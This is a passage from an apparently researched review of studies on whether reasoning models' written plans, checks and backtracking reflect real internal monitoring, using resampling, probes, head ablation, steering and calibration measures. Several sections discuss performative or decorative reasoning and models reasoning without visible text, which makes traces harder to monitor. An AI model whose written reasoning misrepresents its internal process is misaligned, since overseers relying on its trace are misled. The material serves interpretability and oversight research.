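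Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on as it writes. Some heads consistently focus on a few earlier sentences. Their attention was highest for sentences in which the model plans, expresses uncertainty or checks its work, and low for calculations. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. However, the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiment (rank correlation 0.22), and it also depended on the sentence's position in the trace.

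*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studies how to alter traces so that other models learn less from them. It used the same attention measure on a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 and also found that many of the high-scoring sentences involve planning or reflection. This extends the attention result to another model, but it doesn't test whether those sentences affect the answer.

The resampling experiment is good evidence that planning text can influence what follows, at least on ten problems that the model sometimes solves. It is weaker evidence about subgoal setting, because plan generation includes sentences like "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", which names a method but no intermediate target. The measure also records only how much a sentence changes the answer, so a plan that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as highly as one that leads it to the correct answer.

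### Plans that the model doesn't write down

Resampling can also underestimate planning. Suppose a model has in effect settled on making 8 before it writes "I need 8". If researchers replace that sentence with a vague one, the model may still make 8, and the original sentence will seem unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which any one of several earlier sentences is enough to produce a later one.

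Researchers could test whether the plan came first by trying to predict the target from the model's internal activations before the model writes it. A successful prediction might only mean that the puzzle makes some targets obvious, so they would also need to change those activations and see whether the target changes. This kind of intervention is feasible, since Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in a model's activations for steering planning and backtracking. But making a model plan more often doesn't show that it has already chosen a particular plan.

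### A better measure

A better measure would test how a subgoal affects the rest of the solution. Countdown is well suited to this because a program can do most of the checking.

The simplest test is whether later steps work toward the stated target. After "I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3", the model should combine only those three numbers, stop when it reaches 8 and then multiply by 4. If it goes back to combinations that use the 4, it isn't following its plan. A vague step such as "I'll try some combinations" would fail this test because it doesn't rule anything out.

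Following the plan isn't enough, though, since the model might have taken the same steps without it. Researchers could replace the target and measure how the later steps change. Bogdan and colleagues have a formula for this:

influence on a later step = P(step appears after the original sentence) − P(step appears after a different sentence)

If "30 − 25 = 5" appears in 80% of continuations after "I need 8" and in 20% after other sentences, the influence is 0.6. The method matches sentences by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. This could be a problem for subgoals, because "I need 8" and "I need 2" may have nearly identical representations even though they lead to different calculations. In Countdown, a program could compare the numbers directly.

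Neither test shows whether a model can tell that a plan is failing. To test this, researchers could start some traces with an impossible target, such as making 2 from 25, 3 and 4, and others with a possible one. The puzzles would need to be large enough that the model didn't reach the possible targets immediately. Researchers could then compare how often the model gives up on each kind of target after the same number of failed attempts. If it abandons both kinds equally often, it may be following a limit on attempts. If it abandons the impossible targets more often, it is responding to something about how the search is going. Having a second model read the same failed attempts could show whether the text alone was enough to tell the two kinds apart.

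## Does the written check do the work?

Even a judge that labelled every sentence correctly could mislead us about how much a model checks its work, because a model can write a check that doesn't affect its answer or check a result without writing anything down. In the Countdown trace from the first section, the model writes "That is not 8" and then tries something else. Writing that line may have caused the switch, or the model may have already detected the mismatch and been about to switch anyway. The text would look the same either way, so researchers have to alter the trace or examine the model's internal activity to find out.

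### Changing a step to see whether it matters

If changing a step changes the answer, the step contributed to it. Researchers can test this in several ways:

- They can remove the step, but the model may fill the gap by itself.
- They can alter the step, usually by changing its numbers. A model that notices the error may correct it, which makes the step look less important than it was.
- They can resample the step by having the model write something else in its place many times over, as Bogdan and colleagues did with planning sentences. The new text is natural, but generating so many continuations is expensive.
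- They can cut the trace off after the step and make the model answer immediately. This misses anything the step would have led to later.

Checks are especially hard to test because most of them confirm a result that was already right. Removing one of these checks may leave the answer unchanged even if the check would have caught an error. To learn whether a check works, researchers need to see what happens when the result is wrong.

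Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a measure that does this. They alter a step by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers (or delete the step if it has none). They then stop the trace and measure how probable the model's original final answer is. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

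sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose a model reaches a result and then confirms it with a correct check. With the earlier steps intact, the answer's probability is 0.95 whether or not the researchers alter the check, so the check's necessity is 0. With the earlier steps altered, the probability is 0.70 with the original check and 0.10 with the altered one, so the check's sufficiency is 0.60 and its score is 0.30. The check was redundant in the original trace, but the model would have used it if the earlier work had been wrong.

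Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect in either condition, and they count steps that score 0.005 or less. On competition maths problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. (The paper dates from October 2025, but a later version covers these newer models.)

Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one trace, the model calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005, so the check would have had almost no influence on the answer even if the earlier numbers had been wrong.

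However, most of the decorative steps were ordinary calculations, so the problem isn't specific to checks. Low scores can also have other explanations. If a model can solve the problem from the question alone, no single step will matter much. A change of approach may also help only several sentences later, which an answer given immediately after the change can't show. Some of the published low-scoring examples seem to fit this second explanation, such as a passage in which the model considers different ways to split a quadrilateral into triangles.

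The scores do say something about which text a model needs. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on traces shortened this way. Its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is really a reduction of a third, to about 67% of the original length.)

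### Checks after the answer has settled

Another way to look for checks that don't affect the answer is to find the point where the model settles on it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after every sentence and made the model answer each time. They tested three open models on maths, logic and science questions, and kept only traces in which the reasoning had improved the answer.

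The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. For Gemma 4, the boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, while for gpt-oss-20b it came after 43% to 68%. The rest of the trace contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but these had little or no effect on the forced answer.

This result is partly true by definition. If a late check overturned the answer, the answer would settle only after that check, so the check would count as coming before the boundary. Real revisions did happen earlier in the traces. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b often held one or more confident guesses that it later abandoned, and those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer.

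Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is unfair. When the researchers altered the earlier reasoning, they also removed everything after the boundary, including any rechecks that might have caught the errors. When they altered the later text, the model still had all of its earlier reasoning intact. A fairer test would let the model continue from the altered reasoning and write its own checks. Even in the existing test, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the model was evidently still using some of that text.

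Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may still be useful. It might affect the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and forcing an answer doesn't measure either effect.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

Researchers can also look for signs that the model has evaluated a result internally. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The probe learns a weight for each number in a hidden state *h* and calculates

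p = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To probe for correctness, researchers collect hidden states from points where the model has just reached an answer, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the weights. If the probe then does well on new answers, the hidden states contain information about correctness. That doesn't show that the model uses the information.

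Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did this with six reasoning models. They divided each trace at words like "wait" and "double-check" and trained a probe to predict whether the answer in each piece was right. Many of the best probes were linear, though they also allowed slightly more complex ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on logic problems.

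The information could also have made the models more efficient. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the Llama model as soon as the probe estimated at least an 85% chance that an answer was right, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a 90% threshold, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. The model had enough information to stop earlier but continued anyway, which looks like monitoring without control.

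But the probe may be detecting easy problems rather than correct answers. Most answers to easy problems are right, so this alone could make it fairly accurate. Testing it on right and wrong answers to the same problem would show how much its accuracy depends on problem difficulty.

### Does backtracking follow real doubt?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to track which answer a model favoured as it wrote. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so they used probes that combine information from all the tokens so far. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, these probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start, long before a reader could have inferred it from the text. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the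 probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. On the harder science questions in GPQA, the probe's prediction developed along with the written reasoning.

Backtracking was less common in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, it stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these behaviours occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but a twofold difference is too small to support that claim. Harder questions could also lower confidence and increase backtracking without either causing the other.

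The timing was also inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe's confidence, but not in its GPQA traces. In GPT-OSS 120B's traces, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. Yan and colleagues found a modest link between uncertainty and reflection in the Llama model derived from R1. On grade-school problems, its next-token predictions were more uncertain just before a reflective step than before other steps (average entropy 0.73 against 0.60), although the two groups overlapped a lot.

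The answer in the text can also differ from the one the internal state favours. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose internal state favoured one answer while its written derivation reached a different value. The model then wrote that the result matched none of the options.

### Tracing a check to three attention heads

The clearest evidence that a written check can reflect a real evaluation comes from a model trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle using DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method. By the end of training, the model ended every attempt with either "(this works)" or a note like "(not 28)", so the researchers could examine its hidden states just before each verdict. In most layers, a linear probe could tell right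 attempts from wrong ones more than 90% of the time.

They then looked for the attention heads that made the comparison. When the model had just reached a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the question. When the researchers turned these heads off on 300 puzzles the model had originally solved, the model almost always failed to recognise its own solution and kept trying combinations. Turning off only three of the heads had nearly the same effect.

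So the verdict in this model depends on an actual comparison, and that comparison determines whether the model stops. This is control in a functional sense, but the experiment isn't evidence of privileged access, because both numbers are in the text.

Lee and colleagues also turned off 351 attention heads in a more general model, a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It usually labelled a correct solution as wrong at first, but then corrected itself with remarks like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They therefore claim to have found a necessary component of checking in the small model, not the complete mechanism.

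### Turning reflection up and down

Steering lets researchers change how much a model reflects without editing its text. They first find the direction in the model's hidden states that goes with reflection, then push the hidden states along it:

direction = average hidden state at the start of reflection − average hidden state elsewhere

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

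A positive strength makes reflection more common and a negative one makes it rarer. Yan and colleagues apply the push only at the start of each step, because pushing strongly at every token lowers accuracy. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also scale the push by how far the hidden state already points in that direction.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar direction in base models, before any training in reasoning. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only about 0.6% of its responses on MATH-500. When they gave it reasoning written by a model derived from R1, cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. Its hidden states before reflection also differed from those at similar points, such as the ends of other sentences. Lee and colleagues likewise found that turning off the 33 heads disabled checking in their base model. Further training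 therefore seems to strengthen something already present in base models. However, some of the increase to 18.6% may be imitation, because the borrowed text came from a model that often writes "wait".

The table shows how steering affected accuracy and length on MATH-500. The percentage changes in tokens for the models in Zhu and colleagues are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Study | Less reflection | More reflection |
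|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Zhu and colleagues | Not given | +12.0 points, 106% more tokens |
| R1-derived, 1.5B | Zhu and colleagues | −0.9 points, 22% fewer tokens | +3.3 points, 99% more tokens |
| R1-derived, 7B | Zhu and colleagues | −1.5 points, 32% fewer tokens | +0.8 points, 150% more tokens |
| R1-derived Llama, 8B | Yan and colleagues | −3.8 points, 32% fewer tokens | +0.9 points, 50% more tokens |
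| R1-derived Qwen, 14B | Yan and colleagues | −2.2 points, 32% fewer tokens | +0.4 points, 75% more tokens |
| QwQ-32B | Yan and colleagues | −0.3 points, 21% fewer tokens | No real change, 33% more tokens |

The base model's large gain didn't come just from writing more. When Zhu and colleagues made it continue by adding "wait" to its short responses, it wrote more than it did with steering (about 4,000 tokens) but reached only 46.0%, compared with 56.8% with steering. The steering direction might still do more than trigger checks, for example by making the model work more carefully in general. On GPQA, steering slightly lowered the same model's accuracy.

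The reasoning models already reflected often and gained much less. Reducing their reflection cut their token use by a fifth to a third and usually lowered accuracy by a point or two. Much of their reflection seems unnecessary for the answer, but some of it helps.

Yan and colleagues also sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often the Llama model normally solved them. When they suppressed reflection, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on the easy problems, 6.8 on the medium ones and only 0.2 on the hard ones. This fits the earlier evidence that models mainly repair mistakes on problems within their ability. But there were only 41 medium problems, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

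Steering can even make a model use a check it has already written. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the model then wrote a correct check, but did not use it and answered wrongly. They shifted the check's hidden states along a direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from steps that score zero. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers.

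### Checks that the model doesn't write

Gandhi and colleagues saw the opposite problem in the Countdown training described in the first section. Qwen-2.5-3B stopped writing remarks such as "too high" but still tried combinations until it reached the target. It must have been comparing its results with the target in some way to stop at the right moment.

Lee and colleagues trained a base model of the same family and size on the same puzzle, and their model wrote a verdict after every attempt. A judge would count many verifications in their model's output and hardly any in the other's, although both models try combinations until one works. A useful experiment would test whether the model that hardly ever writes a verdict relies on the same attention heads as theirs. If it does, writing the verdict makes little difference to whether the model checks.

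Some models do nearly all of their reasoning without text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. It can produce an answer after any number of passes, so they could track which answer it favoured at each point. They ran it for 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions. When one question asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

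Cui and Ye counted a backtrack if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different answer later did the same and became the final one. This happened in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the rest. They don't specify whether the 34% is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative. About 52% of the backtracks ended on the right answer, so a gap of 34 points would leave the other cases at about 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put them at about 39%.

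In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the switches weren't random. The model also kept changing its probabilities for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. But nearly half of the backtracks ended on a wrong answer, and comparing cases with and without a backtrack doesn't show what backtracking caused. Since the model can answer after any pass, a better test would compare its answers before and after each switch.

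Huginn is a small model with an unusual design, so these figures may not apply to models that write out their reasoning. But those models can also do a lot of reasoning without writing it out. As described earlier, Gemma 2 9B recovered from most planted mistakes in grade-school maths without writing a correction. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

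### Errors in both directions

A count of written checks can therefore be too high or too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The size of the error can also differ between models. Suppose each model's checks were decorative as often as Zhao and colleagues found its steps to be. If Qwen3.6-35B wrote 20 checks and Nemotron3-Super wrote 12, about eight of each model's checks would affect the answer.

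Changes in the number of written checks during training are just as ambiguous. If a model writes half as many checks after training, it may have dropped checks that did nothing, started making the same checks without writing them down, or stopped making checks it needed. Only the third would necessarily make it worse at catching its mistakes. To tell the third from the first two, researchers could plant the same errors in the model's traces before and after training and measure how often it reaches the right answer, whether or not it mentions the error.

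## Do models that check themselves more also know themselves better?

Researchers can also measure how well a model knows itself without counting anything in its trace. They ask the model how confident it is in each answer and check whether it was more confident when it was right. If verification and backtracking are signs of good monitoring, models that verify and backtrack more should do better on this test.

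### Sensitivity and calibration

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes between metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and metacognitive calibration, which is how well the level of confidence matches the model's accuracy.

A model can have calibration without sensitivity, or the reverse. If it gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence in all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. If it instead reports 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, it is badly overconfident but perfectly sensitive, because its confidence is always higher when it is right. Sensitivity matters more for monitoring, because a model can't choose which answers to recheck unless it can tell right ones from wrong ones.

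The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, which is the AUC from the previous section computed from the model's confidence instead of a probe's score. But AUROC tends to favour accurate models, so a model can look self-aware merely because it is good at the task.

### Separating self-assessment from accuracy

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, offers a correction. Suppose a model has to say whether statements are true or false. Its d′ measures how well it tells them apart:

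d′ = z(share of true statements it calls true) − z(share of false statements it calls true)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that classifies as true 69% of the true statements and 31% of the false ones has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If those rates are 84% and 16%, d′ is 2.

Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The theory predicts what this separation would be for a given d′ if confidence used all the evidence behind the answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ for which this prediction matches the observed separation. The ratio meta-d′ / d′ is 1 if the confidence uses all of that evidence and below 1 if it loses some. It can exceed 1 if the confidence draws on information that the answer didn't use.

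The table compares two invented models that have no bias towards "true" or "false".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Best AUROC the theory predicts for that d′ | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Actual AUROC | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Model B has better self-knowledge by AUROC, but its few mistakes are mostly on statements where its evidence is weak, which makes them easier to spot. Given how much evidence B has, its confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones better than it does. Model A has less evidence, but its confidence separates them as well as that evidence allows. The two measures can disagree this much in practice, too. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AUROC and the ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

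### Limits of these measures

The ratio is hard to apply to the tasks that reasoning models are built for, because calculating d′ requires a fixed set of options, such as true and false, and an olympiad problem has endless possible wrong answers. Liu and colleagues describe the extension to open answers as unexplored. Researchers can calculate AUROC whenever answers can be marked right or wrong, so studies of reasoning models often use it without correcting for accuracy.

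In reasoning tasks, monitoring is also harder to separate from doing the task itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that a test designed for factual recall can conflate the two when researchers apply it to reasoning. A model may be able to tell before it answers whether it can recall a capital city, but it may have to solve an equation to know whether it can.

Results also depend on whether researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number or use the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that these probabilities tend to be more sensitive than stated confidence. One reason may be that models use few of the available numbers. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 improved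 the ratio. The problem is worse in small models, which gave the maximum rating about 92% of the time on average in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

### Evidence that reasoning improves self-knowledge

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. They used six sets of questions, and the models stated their confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The main tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This looks like a copying error, so the true number may differ.)

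Better accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its AUROC was higher (0.72 against 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the trace helped by removing them one at a time from the traces of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They then gave the model the rest of the trace and recorded its stated confidence again. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

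| Trace | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| No trace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

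Yoon and colleagues conclude that backtracking and exploring alternatives matter most. The evidence clearly supports this for calibration but is mixed for sensitivity. On NonambigQA, AUROC fell slightly more when they removed the reasoning about confidence than when they removed the backtracking and alternatives. Removing the backtracking and alternatives may also have caused some of the overconfidence directly, because it left only the parts of the trace that supported the final answer, and such one-sided evidence is likely to make any reader overconfident.

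Another of their experiments is more convincing because it involves no editing. They showed ordinary models three examples of exploratory reasoning and asked them to reason the same way. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.78 while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%, so greater accuracy can't explain the gain.

More checking didn't always mean better self-knowledge. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to make reasoning models keep thinking, the models' calibration did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the extra thinking matters more than the quantity. If so, counting how much a model checks itself is a weaker way to measure metacognition.

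### Evidence that it doesn't

*Thinking Mode Induces Confidence Compression in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result on the same trivia dataset. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 questions with thinking mode on and off. Thinking made them more accurate, but AUROC fell in all three, by 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

This study measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. With thinking on, the variance of that confidence fell to 16% of its level with thinking off. This is probably because the trace already contains the answer by the time the model gives it, so the model assigns those words a probability near 1 whether or not they are correct. If so, the drop reflects this way of measuring confidence more than it reflects self-knowledge, and it needn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who used stated confidence.

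In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better but weren't consistently more sensitive, and in some series the smallest model was the most sensitive. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' long reasoning traces, which they say improved performance but made it harder for the models to judge their own answers. Small models trained on those traces became less sensitive too.

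That last result matters for the proxy because training on a stronger model's traces is a common way to teach a small model to verify and backtrack, and here it made self-assessment worse. But Liu and colleagues point out that the experiments used only digit manipulation tasks. Traces for such tasks may be mostly routine steps, with few of the alternatives that seemed to help in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

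### Predicting success on long tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models on longer tasks. Each model tried to fix 499 real software problems and could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, on each one. After every action, it estimated the probability that it would eventually fix the problem.

Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to do better, because they thought that training in reasoning would encourage realistic confidence and changes of course. Instead, the reasoning models were about as good as the others or worse, both in overconfidence and in AUROC. Experience with a task often didn't help either. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first action. GPT-5.1 was one of them with its reasoning turned off, but not with reasoning set to medium.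 (OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, also improved.)

Claude Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start.

Four reasoning models are too few for a general conclusion, and Barkan and colleagues didn't count checks or correct AUROC for accuracy. Still, a model that checked its progress well should have become less confident as a failing attempt went on.

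### Knowing how long the trace is

We can also test a model's knowledge of its own reasoning with simple facts about the trace, such as its length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't detect how long its own traces were. R1 often writes "wait" and rechecks its work, so frequent checking evidently doesn't guarantee even this much self-knowledge.

However, another study in the survey found that two smaller models derived from R1 have a reliable internal estimate of what fraction of the trace they have completed. Counting the words so far would not be enough to produce this estimate, because the fraction also depends on how much is still to come.

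The survey suggests that R1 and the smaller models may differ fundamentally. A simpler possibility is that the studies measured different things. Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's hidden states that the model doesn't report or use, such as whether its answer is correct (see the previous section). Researchers would have to run both tests on the same model to decide between these explanations.

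### A benchmark for metacognition

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 15 abilities, three of which they class as metacognition:

- **Monitoring.** The model solves a problem that includes irrelevant conditions, then lists the conditions it used.
- **Evaluation.** The model states its confidence in answers to very difficult questions.
- **Reporting.** The model rates statements about itself in a questionnaire designed for people.

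On the whole benchmark, the best model scored slightly above the average of each of three groups of people, but most models scored well below people in metacognition. Li and colleagues conclude that progress in reasoning doesn't necessarily improve these abilities.

The scores are a rough guide to self-knowledge, and none of the three tasks tests control. In the monitoring task, the answer key contains the conditions that the problem requires, so a model could do well by rereading the problem, without any memory of its own reasoning. The evaluation score is 1 minus the calibration error, so a model that got 20% of the answers right and reported 20% confidence in every answer would get a perfect score, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

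### From confidence to action

Cao and colleagues directly tested the link from monitoring to control. Before solving each problem, the models rated their chances of getting it right, with instructions not to calculate anything yet. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in their answer. Their confidence predicted their accuracy but not how long they reasoned. Some models reasoned longer when they were more confident, while others did so when they were less confident.

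This comparison could miss some sensible forms of control. A student with limited time might spend little on easy problems and give up quickly on hopeless ones. She would work hardest on the problems in between, so comparing her effort on the problems she was most and least confident about might show no difference.

Cao and colleagues then supplied the control from outside. They used 100 separate problems to learn a rule that decides from a model's two ratings whether to accept its answer. If the rule rejected the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried again. It could see its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning. These are the results on 1,859 problems in science, coding and images:

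| Method | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts at every problem, then combining them | 53.7% | $1.42 |
| Retrying only when the rule rejects the answer | 56.9% | $0.78 |

The ratings evidently contained useful information that the model's own reasoning had not fully used. But they mainly distinguished between problems. They varied little across attempts at the same problem and didn't reliably identify the best answer. The model may therefore have been judging how hard each problem looked, which another model could do by reading the question. This would not meet the condition of privileged access.

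Other tests also show that monitoring and control do not always go together. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) let 20 models withdraw answers they had already given and, in a separate task, ask for a hint before answering. Claude Sonnet was the best at withdrawing wrong answers while keeping right ones, but it answered without asking for a hint 98.6% of the time. Gemma 27B was much worse at choosing which answers to withdraw, but it answered without asking for a hint only 36% of the time. How often a model seeks help is a poor guide to whether it knows when it needs help, and the same may be true of how often it rechecks its work.

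Barkan and colleagues found the reverse problem in one experiment, where models could accept or decline coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models earned more as they gained experience, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs, but they hardly improved at telling which jobs they could do.

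Training may be able to create a link between a model's confidence and how much it checks its work. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to state their confidence but not to check their work. After training, the models wrote longer responses and checked more when their confidence was low, including on kinds of task outside the training data. A written check from these models would be a better sign of doubt than one from a model that checks everything.

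### Tests modelled on animal studies

Animals can't state their confidence, so psychologists infer it from what they do. Rats, for example, wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in their decision. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* notes that this pattern closely matches the explicit confidence reports of people and monkeys.

Christopher Ackerman applied the same idea to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In one game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, so it scores best by answering only the questions it is likely to get right. In the other, it has to anticipate what answer it would give and use that knowledge. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of both abilities, but the evidence was limited and depended on the context.

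These games provide some of the best positive evidence, because a model can't succeed at them just by using words that sound reflective. A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, replicated the finding that models act on their confidence, but the results varied between factual and reasoning questions and between multiple-choice and short answers. They varied partly because some models chose to answer more readily than others, which can make a cautious model look more or less self-aware than it is. The games don't show whether the models that did well also wrote more checks.

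### Confidence and backtracking in the same trace

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting self-checking with self-knowledge in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it repeated that answer, proposing it five to nine times on average before it stopped.

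After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues asked for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. If confidence controlled when a model stopped, it should have been clearly higher before a stop than before more reasoning. But the rank correlation between confidence and stopping was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. (Stops are rare compared with proposals, so even a perfect relationship could have reached only just under 0.6.)

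The relationship looked stronger in the models' hidden states. Cheng and colleagues found the direction that separates high from low stated confidence, then steered the models along it from the middle of a trace. Steering towards high confidence removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy, while steering towards low confidence added about five proposals and 2,500 tokens.

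So something related to confidence can influence how much a model rechecks, which supports the proxy. But a second direction, which separated stopping from continuing, changed backtracking just as effectively with much less effect on stated confidence, so a model can backtrack more without becoming much less confident.

The link between confidence and stopping also differed between models. In the two models trained with reinforcement learning, a hidden state's position along the confidence direction correlated with stopping (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the third, which learned to reason from R1's traces, the correlation was zero. Its own traces also contained plenty of rechecking, so counting backtracking alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Cheng and colleagues caution that models may rely on this direction less in normal use than under steering.

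Even a strong link between confidence and backtracking wouldn't show that the confidence was accurate. A model could recheck whenever its confidence was low but have low confidence in steps that were correct.

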